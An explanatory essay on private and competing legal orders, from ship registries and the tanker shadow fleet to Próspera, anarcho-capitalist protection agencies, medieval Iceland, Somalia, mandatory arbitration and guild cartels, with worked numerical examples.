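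The Marshall Islands' record is close to that of Greece, a traditional shipping nation. Panama's record is worse than average, and Panama is on the white list only because the 7% yardstick is well above the actual average of about 4%. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

A ship under a black-listed flag can expect more frequent inspections, which reduce what an owner gains by neglecting repairs. Suppose neglect saves $300,000 a year and a detention costs $200,000 in lost income and urgent work. With one inspection a year and a 10% chance of detention, the expected cost is $20,000. With two inspections and a 50% chance of detention at each, it is $200,000, still less than the saving. The threat of a ban therefore matters most, since a banned ship may lose much of its trade.

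Other regions have copied the system. The Tokyo MoU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, made 35,546 inspections in 2025. In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it claims that the region's falling casualty rate proves that inspections work. The falling rate is consistent with that claim, but better ships would also have reduced accidents.

### Tankers that avoid the ports

Port inspectors cannot check a ship that never enters their ports. The shadow fleet, a group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, carries oil for countries under sanctions. It grew quickly after Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. In August 2025 the shipbroker BRS counted 1,140 such tankers, more than 18% of the world's total, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026).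 The Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says* (2026) reports that Ukraine's government had listed 1,404 vessels by May 2026. The counts differ partly because the fleet has no official definition.

Pressure on the large registers worked fairly well. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Panama removed shadow-fleet ships, and that an American pressure group found that no tankers suspected of carrying Iranian oil flew Liberia's flag. But the ships moved to smaller registers, and some then sailed under false flags, using certificates that came from fraudulent registries or named countries that had not registered them. UNCTAD reports that the average time a ship took to change flag after being sanctioned halved in 2025.

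A false flag is riskier for the owner than a lenient one. Under Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a merchant ship on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the ship has no nationality. European Union forces had boarded six suspected shadow-fleet tankers by the end of August 2026 (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). On 13 November they boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, found that its Zimbabwean flag was false, and let it sail on (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker*, 2026). On 1 December the EU announced its first such boarding in the Arabian Sea. The tanker, the *Soufia 1*, had no nationality and was under EU, American and British sanctions, but gCaptain reported its release a day later (*EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*,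 2026).

Article 110 lets a navy check a ship's nationality but does not specify what the navy may do if the ship is stateless, and governments disagree about whether they can seize it. Some act under their own laws. European countries had seized more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers since the start of 2026, according to a Reuters count cited in Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026). Russia has responded by sending warships to escort tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic.

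A real flag still gives strong protection, even to a ship accused of serious damage. On Christmas Day 2024 the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, damaged a power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finland detained the ship and prosecuted its officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage happened outside Finnish territorial waters. It held that the flag state or the officers' home countries had jurisdiction.

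Port control depends on ships needing the ports, as the shadow fleet shows. Russia supplies the cargo and buyers elsewhere accept it, so these tankers can do without European ports, and a ban does them little harm.

### Race to the bottom or useful competition?

Critics of flags of convenience describe a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract or keep business until the rules protect no one. Defenders reply that competition makes governments, like shops, offer good service at a fair price. Libertarian writers go further and would let private firms compete to provide law.

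American lawyers have disagreed about why companies choose Delaware, where most large American companies are registered although few have their headquarters there. William Cary, a former SEC chairman, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had reason to choose states with good law. Later studies of share values produced conflicting results on whether Delaware companies were worth more than those registered elsewhere.

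Winter's argument holds only if the people the law affects can refuse the deal. Investors can decline to buy shares. A seafarer who needs work has much less choice, and the residents of a coast where a tanker runs aground have none.

Shipping offers evidence both for and against a race to the bottom. Norway and Denmark were losing ships to open registers, so in 1987 and 1988 respectively they created second registers that let owners hire foreign crews at lower wages. But Norwegian and Danish ships still have some of the lowest detention rates in the world, so the competition lowered wages without ruining safety.

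The records of the largest open registers give some support to the view that competition between jurisdictions is useful. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, gave the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama at most one bad mark each out of 19. But Panama did this well despite its detentions and abandoned crews, which suggests that the test is not very demanding.

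Safety and wages probably differ because port inspectors check both but enforce very different minimums. International safety rules are detailed, and a detention makes breaking them expensive. The labour rules set basic conditions and require owners to pay what they promised, but they leave pay levels mostly to the market. Good registers therefore compete to keep their ships out of detention, and they would have less reason to if ports stopped inspecting.

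### Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers firms much more freedom than a ship register does. It grew out of the economist Paul Romer's campaign, begun in 2009, for charter cities, which are new cities with better laws than the country around them. In 2012, Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the country's first law allowing such zones. Congress then dismissed four of the judges and, in 2013, amended the constitution and passed a new law allowing zones with their own legal and tax systems.

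Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company, launched its zone in 2020. The company appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council, so it can block most decisions, which need six votes. Businesses in regulated industries can follow the rules of an approved foreign country or propose their own, as long as they carry insurance. Civil disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose arbitrators include retired American judges. Honduran criminal law still applies. Taxes are very low, and businesses pay about 1% of their revenue.

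The arrangement combines private ordering with a choice of jurisdiction. The company writes rules and supplies judges, but it has that power only because Honduras granted it.

Xiomara Castro won the Honduran presidency after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the law authorizing them. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by a narrow majority that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera continued to operate, arguing that Honduras had promised investors 50 years of legal stability.

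In December 2022 the company brought a claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. It sought up to $10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual GDP. The company had invested a small fraction of that amount, and most of the claim is for expected profits. Honduras withdrew from the Centre in August 2024, but this did not end existing cases. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected its argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The claim was still pending when Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. His election made a settlement more plausible, but a president cannot overturn the Supreme Court's ruling.

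Shipowners have little need for legal claims against the state where they register. Panama knows they could move to the Marshall Islands within days if it doubled its fees. A firm that cannot move, such as one with buildings in Próspera on Roatán, has to rely on the host state's promise. If the state breaks that promise, the firm depends on foreign arbitrators and the courts of other countries to collect. Próspera offered firms faster approvals and lighter regulation, but so far it has spent most of its existence in a slow legal dispute with the state that created it.

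## Could rival private agencies replace the state altogether?

Some libertarians would go further than Próspera and do without a host state. They propose that people hire competing firms, called protection agencies, to defend them, settle their disputes and enforce the results. Nobody would pay taxes for these services, and no agency would have a monopoly on force. A system in which several providers of law compete or overlap in one territory is called polycentric law.

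### Safety as a product

The Belgian economist Gustave de Molinari, in *The Production of Security* (1849), reasoned that if competition makes salt cheaper, it should make safety cheaper too. Customers would check that an agency was strong enough to protect them, that it would not attack people itself, and that no rival offered better terms. They would pay a premium and agree in advance to penalties for any crimes they committed. Because customers could leave, agencies would have to move towards "faster, more complete and better justice".

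As an example, Molinari quoted Adam Smith on the English royal courts, which once earned part of their income from litigants' fees and attracted cases by working quickly. The example supports his case less well than he thought, because plaintiffs chose the court, and the legal historian Daniel Klerman later found that judges who depended on fees tended to favour plaintiffs.

*Power and Market*, by the American economist Murray Rothbard, sets two conditions for a free market in defence. Firms must earn their money from willing customers, and none may claim a compulsory monopoly of police or courts. His *For a New Liberty* describes how trials would work. If Jones accuses Brown of robbery, Jones's court hears the case. If it convicts Brown, he can go to his own court, and if that court acquits him, the two courts pick an appeals judge whom both trust. A decision by any two courts is final.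 All courts would follow a single code that forbids aggression against people or their property.

David Friedman, another American economist, proposes no such code. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, he expects firms to produce law for profit "just as books and bras are produced today". Agencies would choose the courts whose law their customers wanted to live under. Friedman admits that the result might not be libertarian, since agencies would supply a ban on heroin if nearly everyone wanted one badly enough to pay for it.

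### The stolen television

In Friedman's best-known example, a man's television goes missing. His agency, Tannahelp, checks a camera in his living room and finds a picture of Joe Bock carrying the set out. Its agent asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the agency's trouble. Joe denies everything, and when the agent threatens to send six large men, Joe says his own agency, Dawn Defense, will protect him.

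Suppose winning the dispute is worth $500 to either agency, because it keeps a customer, and a fight costs each $5,000. If both insist and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect to lose $4,750, the $5,000 cost minus an expected gain of $250. If both back down, assume they split the difference.

| | Dawn insists | Dawn backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Tannahelp insists | Each loses $4,750 | Tannahelp gains $500, Dawn nothing |
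| Tannahelp backs down | Dawn gains $500, Tannahelp nothing | Each gains $250 |

An honest arbitrator who charges each agency $50 gives each an expected $200. This is far better than fighting, and neither agency has to surrender. If the arbitrator finds Joe guilty, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp collects the set. If not, Tannahelp compensates Joe and Dawn. The agencies have a commercial reason to accept arbitration, since a firm that fought would have to pay its guards more and raise its prices, and would lose customers to a third agency.

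Friedman expects agencies to choose their arbitrators before anyone knows which clients will be accused. This answers the objection that a murderer would never agree to a strict judge, because the agency makes the choice, and most of its clients worry more about being robbed than about being punished for robbery.

Agencies would also bargain over the law. Suppose one agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year in total for a court that executes murderers, and another's would pay $40,000 for one that does not. The second agency offers the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty, and both end up better off.

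The outcome of this bargain depends on how much people will pay for a law, not on how many people want it. Friedman thinks that protects minorities, because someone whom a law would oppress will usually pay more to stop it than someone who wants to control other people's behavior will pay to keep it. But what people can pay depends on what they own. If rich residents would pay $1 million to ban street trading and a thousand traders can raise only $200,000 between them, the ban wins, although the traders lose their living. For the very poor, Rothbard proposes charity, including free help from agencies that want goodwill. He adds that poor people already pay for the police through their taxes.

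### Would one agency win?

The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that individuals have strong rights before any state exists. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state would emerge from competing agencies anyway, without violating those rights. His argument has four steps:

1. People without a state hire agencies, because protecting oneself is difficult.
2. When agencies clash, one may win regularly, or each may win near its own base, or they may be evenly matched and agree on a common judge. Each way, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement.
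3. A few people refuse to join and enforce their own rights. They may punish the innocent, so the dominant agency may forbid them to use unreliable procedures against its clients.
4. The ban puts these people at a disadvantage, so the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to pay is to protect them too.

The agency now controls the use of force in its area and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

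Friedman argues against the second step on the grounds that war drives customers away. An agency that "settles its disputes on the battlefield has already lost", because clients do not want fighting in their front gardens. He also doubts that large agencies would be efficient. Judging by American police forces, he thinks an agency protecting a million people would be far too big, and he guesses that the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than three.

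An anthology from the Independent Institute, a libertarian research group, includes Nozick's chapter with replies by Rothbard and Roy Childs, who attacked the later steps of his argument. Rothbard objected that risk is not aggression, and that an agency entitled to forbid risky behaviour could lock up anyone who seemed dangerous. Childs argued that, by Nozick's own standard, nobody could rightfully suppress a new agency whose procedures were as reliable as the dominant one's, so the monopoly would last only as long as customers wanted it to.

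Childs's point is a strong objection to the claim that the monopoly is rightful, but it does little to show that the monopoly would not form. The most likely route in Nozick's second step is agreement on a common judge, which Friedman also recommends. Nozick and Friedman disagree about whether many firms that use the same courts amount to one agency. If 10,000 agencies each made a separate agreement with every other, they would need almost 50 million agreements. Agencies far apart would rarely meet, but even a few hundred in one region would find it easier to share a handful of courts.

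### If they can cooperate, can they collude?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994) that those shared courts are the danger. A supermarket can ignore its rivals, but an agency needs their cooperation, since nobody wants a protector whose decisions other agencies disregard. The agencies must also be able to punish an outlaw firm that shelters criminals. Cowen says they could punish a firm for charging less in the same way, by refusing to deal with it or by attacking it. They could then divide up the territory and start collecting taxes. He thinks the important number is how many independent bodies can give a final ruling, not how many agencies there are, since countries already have many police forces.

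Caplan and Stringham (2003) reply in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen confuses two kinds of cooperation. Arbitration enforces itself because each agency does better by arbitrating than by fighting, but a cartel does not, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argue that arbitration also takes a good deal. Agencies must decide who belongs to the network, which rules apply, who may judge and how to expel a member that ignores a ruling. A network that can do this can also refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns.

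In the television example, a member that expects Young Guns to back down earns $500 by insisting and only $200 by arbitrating. Refusing to arbitrate benefits the member directly, unlike keeping prices high. A member that gave way might also lose clients to tougher firms. The network could also threaten to expel members that make deals with newcomers, or to stop hiring arbitrators who hear their cases. Most of the agencies could use the same threats to force an agency that tolerated drugs to ban them.

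The calculation changes if Young Guns can fight back, because the member then risks losing $4,750. Collusion is therefore most likely where a few established agencies are much stronger than any newcomer, so Friedman's forecast of many small firms matters more than Cowen acknowledges.

Cowen and Sutter compare the network of private agencies to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges set up in the early 1900s to make football less violent. The association needed the power to write rules and identify colleges that broke them, and it later used that power as a cartel to stop colleges from paying their players. Colleges began paying athletes directly in 2025, after antitrust lawsuits in public courts rather than competition from a rival association.

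In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would lose customers without much coordination, and with Cowen that collusion is a serious worry. He suggests private law under antitrust regulation. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't replace the state altogether, because the regulator would need the power to overrule the agencies.

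### Who would write the precedents?

In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner point out that a court settles the dispute in front of it and, by giving its reasons, also shows other people what the rule is. Litigants pay a private judge for the settlement but have little reason to pay for the rule, which mostly benefits strangers.

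Suppose a clear written ruling would cost an extra $1,000 and save $100 in each of 50 later disputes. The ruling would be worth $5,000 in total, but two litigants who each expect only one such dispute will pay at most $200 for it. A private judge may also prefer to be vague, because clear rules reduce the number of future cases. Competing judges might also produce rules that contradict one another.

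Friedman's system partly avoids this problem because the customers of his courts are agencies. An agency that expected to have 30 of the 50 disputes would save $3,000, so it would be willing to pay for the ruling. Courts could also adopt the same law if customers found differing laws confusing, as paper makers settled on standard sizes.

Arbitration gives mixed evidence on whether private agencies would produce legal rules. The cotton merchants' tribunals wrote opinions, but the American Arbitration Association discouraged them. Lasting groups like the cotton trade can evidently bear the cost of making rules. Landes and Posner's objection that private judges have little incentive to create precedent holds best for accidents between strangers, unless agencies are large enough to expect many such accidents.

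### The fear of warlords

Critics also worry that an agency will rob people. Friedman replies that stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner. If a television is worth $300 to its owner and $100 to a thief, owners will pay more for protection than thieves will pay for help in stealing, so honest agencies can outspend criminal ones. Rothbard adds that the other agencies would band together against a bandit firm, and that nobody would see its demands as legitimate taxes. People obey governments partly because they think governments have a right to rule, and they would not think this of a bandit firm.

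Friedman's argument works for televisions but less well for land or people. A warlord who takes over a valley can tax it every year and doesn't have to sell anything at a discount. Owners can outspend him only if they pool their money, and each would rather let the neighbours pay. If agencies overcome that problem and band together, Cowen's objection applies.

Defending against foreign armies is even harder. Rothbard believed that guerrillas would make a stateless country too costly to occupy. Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem", and the economics website Econlib praises him for conceding that anarchists, including himself, have no good solution yet.

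### Iceland, 930 to 1262

Defenders of polycentric law usually start with medieval Iceland. Tom Bell's *Privately Produced Law* quotes Friedman's remark that its institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to see how far markets could replace government.

Medieval Iceland had a legislature and courts but no king, police or army. It had fewer than 50 chieftaincies, which could be sold or inherited, and each gave its owner the right to sit in the legislature and name judges. Each farmer had to follow a chieftain but could switch to another once a year. Victims or their families brought their own lawsuits, even over killings, and the usual penalty was a payment to them. A loser who refused to pay became an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty.

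Medieval Iceland's system is a good test of private enforcement but a poor test of competing law, because all Icelanders lived under the same code. It could also be slow. The Althing, the national assembly where the main courts sat, met for about two weeks each summer, so someone with a grievance in July might wait most of a year.

A victim too weak to sue could transfer the claim to someone stronger in exchange for a share of the payment. Friedman points out that this gave poor people something to sell, whereas a poor victim today may have to wait for a prosecutor to take an interest. But the sagas, medieval prose accounts of Icelandic feuds, describe farmers who had to give up land for a chieftain's help. Icelanders also kept slaves for the first century or more, and slaves could not choose a chieftain.

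By the early thirteenth century, six families controlled most of Iceland's chieftaincies. They fought one another for decades, with King Haakon of Norway backing some of them, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler. Icelanders considered this period intolerably violent, but Friedman estimated in 1979 that its rate of killings per head was roughly the same as the murder rate in the United States of his day. His estimate relies on deaths recorded in the sagas, which probably omit obscure victims, but it is still a reason not to assume that the system's final years were exceptionally deadly.

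Some defenders blame the collapse on a tithe, a church tax introduced in the 1090s. Chieftains who owned churches kept part of it, so their income no longer depended on pleasing their followers. The law also limited the number of chieftaincies, so dissatisfied farmers could not turn to a new one. On this account, the system failed because chieftains no longer had to compete. That is plausible, but it also supports Cowen's argument, since the chieftains sat in the legislature that passed the tithe. Still, the system lasted more than 300 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that private enforcement must collapse at once.

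Rothbard preferred the example of Celtic Ireland, where private jurists called brehons judged disputes and people pledged their own property to guarantee one another's debts. He describes 80 to 100 small political units that people could freely leave. Irish law recognised slavery and scaled compensation to the victim's rank, so it protected the poor less than the rich.

### Somalia after 1991

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson asked whether Somalis were worse off without a government, and compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of the old regime with figures for 2000–2005. Fourteen had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years and infant deaths fell from 152 to about 115 per 1,000 births, but adult literacy and school enrolment fell.

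His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He compares statelessness only with Siad Barre's dictatorship, which had bombed its own cities. His two periods also leave out the war and famine of 1991–92, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. Some of the improvement may have come from medical advances that reached many poor countries over those years, and from the large sums Somalis abroad sent home. The figures are good evidence that a predatory state can be worse than none, but only weak evidence of how private agencies would perform in a country with working courts.

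Most Somalis settled disputes through customary law, called *xeer*. Clan elders negotiate compensation, and a group of male relatives pays it together, traditionally 100 camels for a man's death and 50 for a woman's. Elders can meet within days to prevent revenge. Because relatives share the cost, they have a reason to restrain one another. But payment depends on the threat of revenge. Members of small or unarmed clans often could not collect, and armed groups drove many of them from their land.

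The clans did not compete for customers as Friedman's agencies would, since people are born into them. The nearest thing to a market was in Mogadishu, where businesses paid militias for protection and later funded Islamic courts that offered better order. In June 2006 those courts joined forces, expelled the warlords and ruled the city until Ethiopian troops drove them out in December. The courts had combined into something close to a government, as Nozick and Cowen would expect, although many residents welcomed it.

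Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that grew out of those courts, still judges disputes. Residents of government-held areas have taken land cases to its courts, which decide quickly and rely on terror, so few losers dare to ignore their rulings. This is the clearest case in the debate of people choosing a rival court for its speed.

### Evidence and consent

Economists could settle several of these disputes by studying how large an efficient agency would be, how much a fight costs compared with what the winner gains, and whether a newcomer could survive if established agencies refused to arbitrate. Iceland and Somalia suggest that private enforcement can last for some time and that the strong tend to combine. Neither had Friedman's competing commercial agencies, and advocates have no full-scale example of them. Critics take the lack of one as a sign that the system is unstable. Advocates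 answer that states crush or absorb any rival, and states have done the same to many stateless societies that were working tolerably well.

Better data would not settle what makes enforcement rightful. Friedman defines a government as an "agency of legitimized coercion" because it does things that people would call robbery or kidnapping if a private person did them. The private agencies he proposes would claim no right that an individual lacks, and would owe damages if they arrested the wrong person. Anyone who accepts his definition will see a moral difference between an agency and a state, even if both enforce their rules in the same way.

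Others find it hard to tell private governance from a state. In another debate in Cato Unbound, the economist Edward Stringham defends private governance as something people join by contract and can leave. A respondent who largely agrees with him describes a private estate that charges compulsory fees, hires one security firm and lets residents vote or move out. The respondent asks how this differs from a state, and notes that his own children were born into such a community and chose its rules no more than they chose Virginia's. A defender can answer that leaving an estate is easier than leaving a country, which is a real difference but only one of degree.

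The same problem arises for people who have not hired an agency. If Joe Bock had never hired Dawn Defense, Tannahelp could try him before a court he had not chosen and collect the television by force. Friedman and Rothbard would say that Tannahelp may do this only if Joe is guilty, and that he may sue if he is innocent. But the right to sue protects him only if another agency will take his case.

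## What do private legal orders cost outsiders?

Defenders of private orders often answer complaints about fairness by pointing to consent. A New York diamond dealer signs the Diamond Dealers Club's bylaws, knows who the arbitrators are and can resign. By joining, they argue, he accepted the risk that the rules might later work against him.

Consent can justify private rules only for people who had a choice. A craftsman whom a guild refused to admit never agreed to its rules, and neither did the customers who paid its prices. Others sign terms they do not understand or cannot refuse. Such people can be shut out of a trade, charged higher prices, harmed by a contract between others, or deprived of the precedents and information that a public case would have produced.

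### Signing without choosing

Consent is especially weak in the arbitration clauses that American companies put in contracts with employees and customers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives the extreme example of Wells Fargo, a bank that opened about 5 million accounts without customers' permission. When customers sued over these accounts, the bank relied on arbitration clauses in its terms of service.

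The Economic Policy Institute's *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* describes Alexander Colvin's 2017 survey of 627 workplaces. He estimated that 56.2% of nonunion private-sector employees, about 60.1 million people, had to take legal disputes with their employer to arbitration. About 24.7 million of them had also given up the right to join a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The 60.1 million figure may be too high for 2017, because Colvin surveyed only workplaces with at least 50 employees and larger employers use these clauses more. But in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld class-action waivers in employment contracts, which gave employers another reason to adopt them.

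Few of these employees ever file a claim. Colvin put the number of cases at about 1,880 a year, or one for every 32,000 employees covered. The law professor Cynthia Estlund compared filings by employees who must arbitrate with filings by those who can sue. According to The Regulatory Review, she estimates that employees file under 2% of the claims subject to mandatory arbitration, leaving as many as 722,000 unfiled. Some of these disputes probably ended in private settlements, and employees who must arbitrate may differ from those who can sue. But even if her estimate of unfiled claims were ten times too high, most claims would go unfiled.

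For customers, the ban on class actions matters most. Suppose a phone company overcharges a million customers by $30 each. Almost nobody would hire a lawyer over $30, but a class action could recover the whole $30 million. If the contract bans class actions and 1,000 customers arbitrate and win, the company repays $30,000 and keeps $29.97 million.

Employees whose claims are decided in arbitration win less often than those who go to trial. In a 2011 study of American Arbitration Association cases, Colvin found that employees won 21.4% of the cases that arbitrators decided, with a median award of $36,500. In federal discrimination trials, employees won about 36% of the time, and the median award was almost five times as high. Judges dismiss many weak cases before trial, which explains part of the gap. Arbitration took about a year, compared with roughly two for a trial.

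Arbitrators may also favour companies over employees, because companies can hire them again and employees rarely will. Estlund (2018), in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, cites a *New York Times* investigation that found 41 arbitrators who had each handled at least ten cases for one company within five years. More than three dozen arbitrators told the reporters that they felt beholden to companies. The restaurant chain Hooters required employees to choose even their own arbitrator from a list the company had written, until a federal appeals court struck down its arbitration agreement in 1999.

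Claimants' lawyers have used arbitration clauses against companies, which often have to pay most of the fees. The Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, calculated in *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023) that a company facing 5,000 consumer claims would immediately owe the American Arbitration Association more than $13 million at the rates then in force, and another $9.5 million if it wanted rulings. The institute also says in *Private Power Public Harm* (2025) that some law firms filed claims without clients' authorization, including claims for dead people, which would mean that those claimants did not choose arbitration either.

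### Kept out of the trade

From the thirteenth century, people in most European towns needed a guild licence to practise a trade. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) reports that guild masters made up 50–60% of householders in sixteenth-century London and Augsburg, but at most 20% in Paris, Florence and Turin. Most guilds excluded Jews, migrants and the poor, and gave women at best second-class status as masters' widows. The Parisian grocers' guild charged a journeyman, a trained worker who was not yet a master, about nine years' wages to become a master.

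Outsiders who practised a guild's trade risked punishment. In 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for selling foreign nails after the local nailsmith complained. That court was public, and Ogilvie argues that guilds generally obtained such help by sharing their profits with rulers. Guilds weakened in England as industry moved to the countryside, where no single city could enforce their rules. Guilds are therefore better evidence of what private orders do with state backing than of what they can do alone.

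Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, writes that people without family or community ties to the diamond trade have almost no chance of entering it, because they need a good reputation to get credit and need to trade to earn one. The system therefore keeps out many honest people along with the thieves. Richman thinks it also protects old habits, since new firms tend to bring the largest improvements to an industry.

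### Paying the cartel's price

The threat of expulsion that enforces contracts can also enforce a price-fixing agreement. If it deters a member from breaking a contract for a gain of 90, it also deters the member from undercutting an agreed price for the same gain. Undercutting may be easier to detect, because the seller has to tell customers about the lower price.

Suppose the weavers in a town could sell 10,000 bolts of cloth at 100 pence each, which just covers their costs. Their guild sets the price at 120 pence, and sales fall to 8,000. The weavers gain 160,000 pence. Their customers lose that amount plus roughly another 20,000, because some people who would have paid between 100 and 120 pence now go without. The town as a whole is therefore about 20,000 pence poorer.

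Quality rules can serve the same purpose. In 1661 a German guild refused to approve Jacob Zeyher's cloth on the grounds that he made "absolutely terrible cloths" and sold them very cheaply. Zeyher replied that his customers wanted cloth like that.

Few price records survive, so Ogilvie looks at what happened to trade when guilds gained or lost their privileges. After the German Hansa, a league of merchant guilds, obtained exclusive rights over the Skåne fairs in about 1370, fewer English and Dutch merchants came and the fairs shrank. In the 1760s the woollen industry in Brno grew rapidly once the weavers' guilds lost control of entry and technology. Rulers may have been more willing to remove privileges where trade was already growing, so no single case proves much. The pattern is more convincing because, in several countries, trade shrank when guilds gained privileges and grew when they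 lost them.

Ogilvie points out that outsiders paid heavily to get around guild rules. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with one to two years' wages. Ogilvie is responding to some historians' argument that people broke the rules too often for them to matter.

### When is a boycott legal?

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, so courts do not ask whether they did any good. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The Supreme Court long treated group boycotts as illegal *per se*. In 1941 it ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court would not consider whether the boycott was reasonable, and said it would be unlawful even if copying were a legal wrong in every state.

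That reasoning threatens the diamond dealers' system. The Club's bylaws do not forbid members to trade with someone it has expelled, but members turn down profitable deals with them. Richman argues that refusing makes little sense unless each dealer expects the others to refuse too, so a court could infer an agreement to boycott. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the automatic ban, but he thinks the Club could still have difficulty under a strict reading of the cases.

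Richman believes banning the system would be a mistake. Ordinary sales backed by public courts give dealers too little protection against theft. A single large company could avoid many sales on credit, but its employees would have less reason than independent dealers to search for the best buyer for each stone. The boycott provides security and strong incentives, but it excludes people. Richman would therefore allow boycotts that make up for the weakness of public courts more efficiently than the alternatives.

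Richman also describes cases in which the Club used its power against people who had cheated nobody. In 1949, when more than 80% of its members were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of victims, it resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods, the same penalty it used for unpaid debts. The Justice Department sued, and the Club did not contest the charge. Richman also finds Martin Rapaport's expulsion more troubling than Bernstein does, because he thinks it shows how established dealers can use a boycott against an innovator.

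His test is harder for judges to apply than a ban, because they would have to estimate how well the alternatives work. But the Club's cases suggest that judges could start by simply asking whether the person it punished had broken a contract. Neither Rapaport nor the dealers in German goods had broken one.

### Harm outside the contract

Some private orders enforce their rules by hurting people who had nothing to do with the dispute. If a medieval merchant defaulted, his creditor's guild could retaliate against every member of his guild. This gave his own guild a reason to discipline him, but it also made trade riskier for innocent merchants, some of whom asked rulers to outlaw the practice.

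Private deals can also affect outsiders without anyone intending to punish them, as when banks manipulated LIBOR and changed what strangers paid on their loans. Two parties will sign a deal that earns them $10,000 each even if it costs their neighbours $50,000. The neighbours could in theory pay them not to, but they would have to know about the deal in time, agree on how to share the cost, and accept paying to avoid harm.

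### Cases without a public record

Anyone can read the complaint that starts a lawsuit, but most arbitration is private from start to finish. Estlund writes that arbitrators' decisions are usually brief and rarely published, so courts and the public learn less about how the law applies. The cotton merchants' tribunals do circulate their opinions, but only to members. In 2016 Lord Thomas, then England's most senior judge, warned that commercial arbitration was depriving the common law of the cases it needs to develop.

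Secrecy also protects repeat offenders. If five employees each win a confidential award over the same manager's harassment, a sixth can take the job without knowing about any of the awards. Confidential awards warn nobody, unlike the photographs the Diamond Dealers Club posts, so the company has less reason to fear for its reputation.

Estlund concedes that courts have become less public too. Civil trials are now rare, and most cases end in confidential settlements or unpublished rulings. But a lawsuit that settles still leaves the complaint on the public record.

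### Do outsiders gain anyway?

Private orders can benefit outsiders by making trade cheaper. If dealers can safely sell on credit, people who buy engagement rings may pay less, and Richman notes that a club of about 1,800 members would find it hard to fix prices. Companies say that arbitration saves on legal costs, and competition may force them to pass some of the savings on. Savings on lawyers' fees can help everyone, but keeping $29.97 million in overcharges helps customers only if the company lowers its prices by at least as much. Even then, the people it overcharged may not be the ones who benefit.

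Another reply is that public courts also fail outsiders, as the nail-seller discovered. The law professor Samuel Estreicher argued in 2001 that lawsuits serve a few well-paid employees and leave most others with nothing, because lawyers will not take small cases. He thought arbitration would give ordinary workers a cheaper hearing. This is a good argument for offering arbitration, but the filing figures suggest that ordinary workers rarely get that hearing. Letting employees choose arbitration after a dispute arises would keep the benefit without forcing arbitration on anyone.

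### What states can do

States have four main remedies, and each misses some outsiders:

- **Antitrust law** can break up a cartel or make an association readmit someone. It does little for a person who signed a one-sided arbitration clause.
- **Mandatory rules** override what people signed. In 2022 Congress let employees and customers who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite an arbitration clause, but most other claims must still go to arbitration.
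- **Refusal to enforce** lets a court reject an award that violates public policy. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that this includes awards that breach European competition law. But cartel members who arbitrate among themselves and pay promptly never need a court.
- **Disclosure** makes private decisions easier to check. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about consumer and employment cases, and Colvin's study of win rates relied on that data.

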